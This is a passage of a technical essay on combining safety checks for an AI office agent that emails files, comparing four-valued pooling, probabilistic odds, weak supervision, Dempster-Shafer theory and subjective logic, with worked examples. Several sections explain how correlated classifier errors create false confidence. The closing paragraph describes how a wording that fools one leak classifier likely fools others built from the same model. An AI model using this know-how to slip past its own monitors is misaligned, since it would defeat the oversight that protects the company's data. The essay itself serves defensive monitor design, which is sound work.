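The agent needs to know whether the recipient is a partner and the file is not confidential. The sources conflict on both halves of this claim, so Belnap's table returns conflict for the whole. But evaluating the whole claim source by source gives a clear denial. The second and third sources reject it, and the first can't judge it without information about the recipient. The table returns conflict because it combines the third source's support for one half with the first source's support for the other, even though no source supports both.

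### How much of this applies to safety checks

The objection mostly doesn't apply to pooling. Bruns and Huth treat the four values as responses that policies give to a request, not as truths to be inferred. A pooled verdict only records which sides have evidence, so a hidden link between two checks can't make it wrong. The same is true of deny-overrides and priority.

The objection does apply when a developer uses ∧ or ∨ to combine factual claims, and also when an input is missing. Suppose the company has two rules for partners. One grants an email if the file is unmarked, and the other grants it if the file is marked and the agent encrypts the message. The agent has encrypted its message, but the file server is down, so each rule on its own could return grant or no opinion. Pooling these possible verdicts leaves both results open, and the agent holds the email back. Yet one of the two rules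 must grant it, because the file is either marked or unmarked.

This is another form of "p or not p". As with other missing inputs in PBel, the remedy is to evaluate the whole policy once for each possible answer. Dubois lists this method, which philosophers call supervaluation, among the ways to repair three-valued logic. The method becomes slow when many facts are missing, because ten unknown yes-or-no facts require 1,024 evaluations.

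### What four values leave out

A more practical complaint is that the four values contain too little information. Since pooling doesn't count votes, nine grants against one denial give the same result as one grant against nine denials. The values also don't record how strong a verdict is. The log shows the same denial whether the office agent's leak classifier scored an email 0.81 or 0.99.

The simplest fix is to use a bilattice whose values list the checks on each side by name, so a reader can see whether one check objected or nine did. A program can recover the four-valued verdict by testing whether each list is empty, so proofs about that verdict still hold.

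A system can also use more than four values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* describes a server that collects answers from several computers, each of which uses Belnap's four values. If one computer reports grant and another reports conflict, pooling gives conflict and loses the fact that the first computer had found nothing against the action. The server could instead store the set of answers it received. Four values form 16 such sets, and a second server that collects answers from servers like the first would need 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values. The same inferences are valid at every level, so the extra values add detail to the record without changing the logic. The sets also don't record how many computers gave each answer, so nine grants and one denial form the same set as one grant and nine denials.

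Allen and colleagues extend the values differently. Their program uses two questions, one on verifying a claim and one on refuting it, and records unusable answers separately. Each question therefore has three possible results, which makes nine values.

A developer could also replace each bit with a number for the strength of the evidence, but must then choose how to combine the numbers. Taking the larger of two numbers preserves strength, and repeating a verdict changes nothing, but nine weak objections count no more than one. Adding the numbers counts every objection, but a check that runs twice then counts twice. No method can both count objections and leave the result unchanged when a verdict is repeated, since counting means that a repeated verdict has to change the result. To decide whether nine objections should count as nine, the developer needs to know whether the checks' errors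 are independent.

### Three classifiers that agree

Suppose three leak classifiers each misclassify 20% of leaks and 20% of harmless emails. If 2% of all emails are leaks, the odds that a given email is a leak are 1 to 49.

A denial is four times as likely for a leak (80%) as for a harmless email (20%), so each denial multiplies the odds of a leak by 4, and each grant divides them by 4. If the classifiers make their errors independently, three denials multiply the starting odds of 1 to 49 by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which gives 64 to 49, or a 57% chance of a leak. Three grants give odds of 1 to 3,136, or a 0.03% chance.

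Now suppose that the classifiers come from the same base model. On 90% of emails they share a single verdict, which is wrong as often as before, and on the other 10% they err independently. Each classifier on its own is exactly as accurate as it was. The chance that all three deny a leak is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8³ = 0.771,

and the chance that all three deny a harmless email is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.2³ = 0.181.

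Three denials therefore multiply the odds by 0.771 / 0.181, or about 4.3, which is hardly more than a single denial does.

| Verdicts | Chance of a leak, independent errors | Chance of a leak, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| one denial | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| three denials | 57% | 8.0% |
| one grant | 0.51% | 0.51% |
| three grants | 0.03% | 0.48% |

With the losses used earlier to choose a resolution rule, the agent should allow an email if the chance of harm is below 0.22%, ask about it up to 15%, and block it above that. If the developer wrongly assumes that the checks' errors are independent, the agent will block after three denials and allow after three grants. Because the errors are correlated, it should ask in both cases. The mistake about grants is more dangerous, because about one such email in 210 is a leak, while the developer expects only about one in 3,000.

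Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Buying classifiers from three vendors therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

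Pooling avoids this mistake because it ignores repetition. Three grants count as one, whether or not the classifiers are copies of each other. But pooling also ignores the extra evidence that agreement between independent classifiers provides. If ten classifiers have independent errors, nine grants and one denial favour sending the email by 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1, but pooling still reports a conflict.

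### Weak supervision: estimating accuracy without labels

The calculation used known error rates, which normally have to be measured on emails that people have labelled. Weak supervision methods instead estimate the error rates from how often the classifiers agree. The idea goes back at least to 1979, when Dawid and Skene estimated doctors' error rates from their overlapping assessments of patients. The Stanford system Snorkel later made it popular for labelling training data. Its users write short labelling rules that vote on each example or abstain, much like the office agent's checks.

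The simplest version needs three classifiers. A classifier's margin is the share of its verdicts that are right minus the share that are wrong, so a classifier that is right 90% of the time has a margin of 0.8. If errors are independent and each classifier is as accurate on leaks as on harmless emails, the product of any two classifiers' margins equals the share of emails on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, counting only emails on which both gave a verdict.

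| Pair | Agree on | Agreement minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves the square of classifier 1's margin:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

Its margin is therefore 0.8, so it is right 90% of the time. The other two margins are 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6 and 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, which correspond to accuracies of 80% and 70%. Nobody had to label an email. The program can then turn each classifier's verdicts into odds, as before, and give more weight to the better ones. (A margin of −0.8 would fit the figures equally well, so the developer also has to assume that most of the classifiers are better than chance.)

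Correlated errors make this method's estimates badly wrong. Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 are copies that are right 80% of the time, and an independent third is right 70% of the time. The copies always agree, so their number is 1. Each agrees with the third on 62% of emails, so the number for those pairs is 0.24. The formula gives 1 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 1 for the copies, which means an estimated accuracy of 100%. The third classifier's estimated accuracy is only 62%. In more elaborate versions, the developer specifies which classifiers depend on each other or tries to detect this from the data.

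In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) applied weak supervision to AI verifiers, which are models that judge other models' answers. They used it to estimate how much to trust each verifier, and combined many imperfect verifiers to choose the best of several answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The selected answers were about as accurate as those of OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model of the time. Choosing among answers to exam questions is easier than guarding an agent, though, because nobody is trying to fool the verifiers.

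Weak supervision is also unsuitable for some of the office agent's checks. It assumes that every check estimates the same hidden fact, so when checks disagree, at least one must be wrong. The confidentiality rule doesn't estimate anything. If classifiers often pass the files it denies, the method will treat the rule as inaccurate and reduce its weight, although the legal department meant it to apply to those files.

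### Dempster-Shafer theory: leaving some weight undecided

A single probability can't show how much evidence supports it. Dubois notes that even odds can describe either a fair coin or complete ignorance. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a source can leave part of its weight undecided. The source spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of answers, and weight on the set {safe, leak} means the evidence doesn't favour either answer.

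Dubois illustrates this with an unreliable witness, who may be lying or may know nothing and be making the story up. Suppose a classifier reports that an email is safe. There is a 30% chance that it is only guessing, and if it isn't guessing, there is a 10% chance that it has the answer backwards. The weights are

- {safe}: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63
- {leak}: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07
- {safe, leak}: 0.30

The belief that the email is safe is 0.63, the weight that definitely supports that claim. The claim's plausibility is 0.93, the weight that doesn't rule it out. The gap of 0.30 between the two measures ignorance.

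Dempster's rule combines two independent sources that each assign weights to sets of possible answers. It multiplies each weight from one source by each weight from the other and assigns the product to the answers the two sets have in common. If they have none, the rule discards the product. Finally, it rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, showed that Dempster's rule can go wrong when sources strongly disagree. In his example, two doctors make different diagnoses with near certainty, and each gives a 1% chance to the same third disease. Combining their opinions with the rule gives the result that the patient certainly has the third disease. The same kind of error would be more alarming in security, for example if two classifiers were examining a suspicious email.

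| | Phishing | Data theft | Harmless test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Second classifier | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Combined by Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both classifiers assign a weight of 99% to an attack, but they name different kinds of attack. The only answer they share is "harmless test", and the product of their weights for it is 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and rescales 0.0001 to 1, so the combined result is that the email is harmless, with a weight of 100%.

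Defenders of the theory blame the inputs. The first classifier gave data theft a weight of exactly zero, which rules it out, and ordinary probability theory would reach the same conclusion from such inputs. If each classifier moves 10% of its weight to "any of the three", the combined weight on "harmless test" falls from 1 to about 0.01, while phishing and data theft get 0.47 each. The combination still discards 81% of the total weight, so a developer should log that figure as a warning.

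Belnap's logic can handle this email. Both classifiers give evidence against sending it and disagree only about the kind of attack, so the pooled verdict is a denial.

Suppose each check puts all its weight on one set: {safe} for grant, {leak} for deny or {safe, leak} for no opinion. Dempster's rule then gives the same results as pooling, except when one check grants and another denies. In that case the rule discards all the weight and gives no result. A variant of the theory omits the rescaling and keeps the discarded weight as a measure of conflict, which makes it match pooling exactly.

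### Subjective logic: counting evidence

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic also gives each source an opinion with three parts (belief, disbelief and uncertainty) that add up to 1. One way to obtain them is to count evidence. With r pieces for a claim and s against, belief is r / (r + s + 2), disbelief is s / (r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2). A fourth number, the base rate, determines how to divide the uncertainty between belief and disbelief when somebody needs a single probability.

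| Evidence for and against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Pooled verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no opinion |
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | conflict |
| 9 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 | conflict |
| 1 and 9 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.17 | conflict |
| 100 and 100 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | conflict |

The table separates four cases that pooling merges into one. To combine independent sources, the developer adds their counts. Jøsang provides a different operator, based on averaging, for sources that depend on each other, so the developer still has to know whether the sources are independent.

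Subjective logic is also limited, because its three parts add up to 1 and so belief and disbelief can't both be high. An opinion with 100 pieces of evidence on each side could come from two departments with incompatible rules, or from a long record of similar emails, half of which were leaks. The opinion is the same in both cases, but the first needs a decision about the rules and the second needs more evidence about this email.

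### What each method needs and what it provides

| Method | What the developer must supply | What it produces | Effect of copied classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | the verdicts | one of four verdicts, and proofs about them | none |
| Lists of checks | the verdicts and their sources | the same, with names and counts | visible if the names show the common origin |
| Odds from known error rates | labelled emails, a rate of leaks, and independence or a measure of dependence | a probability | false confidence |
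| Weak supervision | many unlabelled emails, at least three classifiers and independent errors | a probability, and estimated accuracies | the copies look better than they are |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | weights for each source, and independence | a range from belief to plausibility | false confidence |
| Subjective logic | counts of evidence, a base rate, and independence or the averaging operator | an opinion with its uncertainty | false confidence if the counts are added |

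Probabilities let a company rank its emails by how likely they are to be leaks, so a reviewer with time for 20 a day can start with the most likely ones. The four verdicts would give the reviewer only an unsorted list of conflicts. The company can also use probabilities to calculate expected costs.

But a weighted sum can't enforce an absolute rule. Suppose the confidentiality rule's denial multiplies the odds of a leak by 1,000. Five grants from independent classifiers that are right 80% of the time divide the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, so they outweigh the denial and the system releases the confidential file. Increasing the rule's weight only raises the number of grants needed. The policy Conf > (Partner ⊕ Pay ⊕ Leak) provably never releases a marked file, however many classifiers grant it.

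### Using both

A developer can use probabilities for checks that estimate the same fact and the four-valued algebra for everything else. In the office agent, the three leak classifiers estimate whether an email is a leak. The partner, confidentiality and payment rules define what the company permits, so they should stay out of that estimate.

The program first combines the three classifiers into one probability and then turns that probability into a verdict, using the cut-offs from the cost calculation:

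Risk = (t if the probability is below 0.22%) ⊕ (f if it is above 15%)

The complete policy is Conf > (Partner ⊕ Pay ⊕ Risk). The proof about marked files still holds, whatever Risk returns.

The estimate of dependence affects whether the agent asks someone before emailing an unmarked file to an unknown recipient, as in request B. If all three classifiers grant the request and the developer has assumed independence, the probability is 0.03%, so Risk grants it and the email goes out. With the correlated figures, the probability is 0.48%, so Risk returns no opinion and the agent asks someone.

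Developers can measure the dependence instead of assuming it, by counting how often each pattern of verdicts occurs among leaks and among harmless emails in a labelled sample. Three classifiers that always answer can produce only eight patterns. In the example, all three miss the same leak 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent and 18% of the time if they are correlated. Among 50 known leaks, developers would expect zero or one joint miss in the first case and about nine in the second, so even a small sample would be enough to tell the cases apart. Ten classifiers can produce 1,024 patterns, which is too many to count one by one, so developers would have to group similar classifiers first.

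The cut-offs still discard information. If all three correlated classifiers deny an email to a partner, the probability of a leak is 8%, so Risk returns no opinion. The partner rule alone then determines the verdict, and the email goes out, even though an 8% risk justifies asking. The program should therefore store the probability next to the verdict and ask whenever the probability is above 0.22%, even if the pooled verdict is a grant. This can only make the agent stricter, so the guarantee about marked files still holds.

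An attacker can also create correlations that no past sample contains. Someone who finds a wording that fools one classifier will try it on the others, and it is most likely to work on those built from the same model. The measured 18% would then be too low for the emails that matter most. A fourth classifier of the same kind would help little against such an attacker, but a rule that relies on something else, such as the label on the file, would help more.
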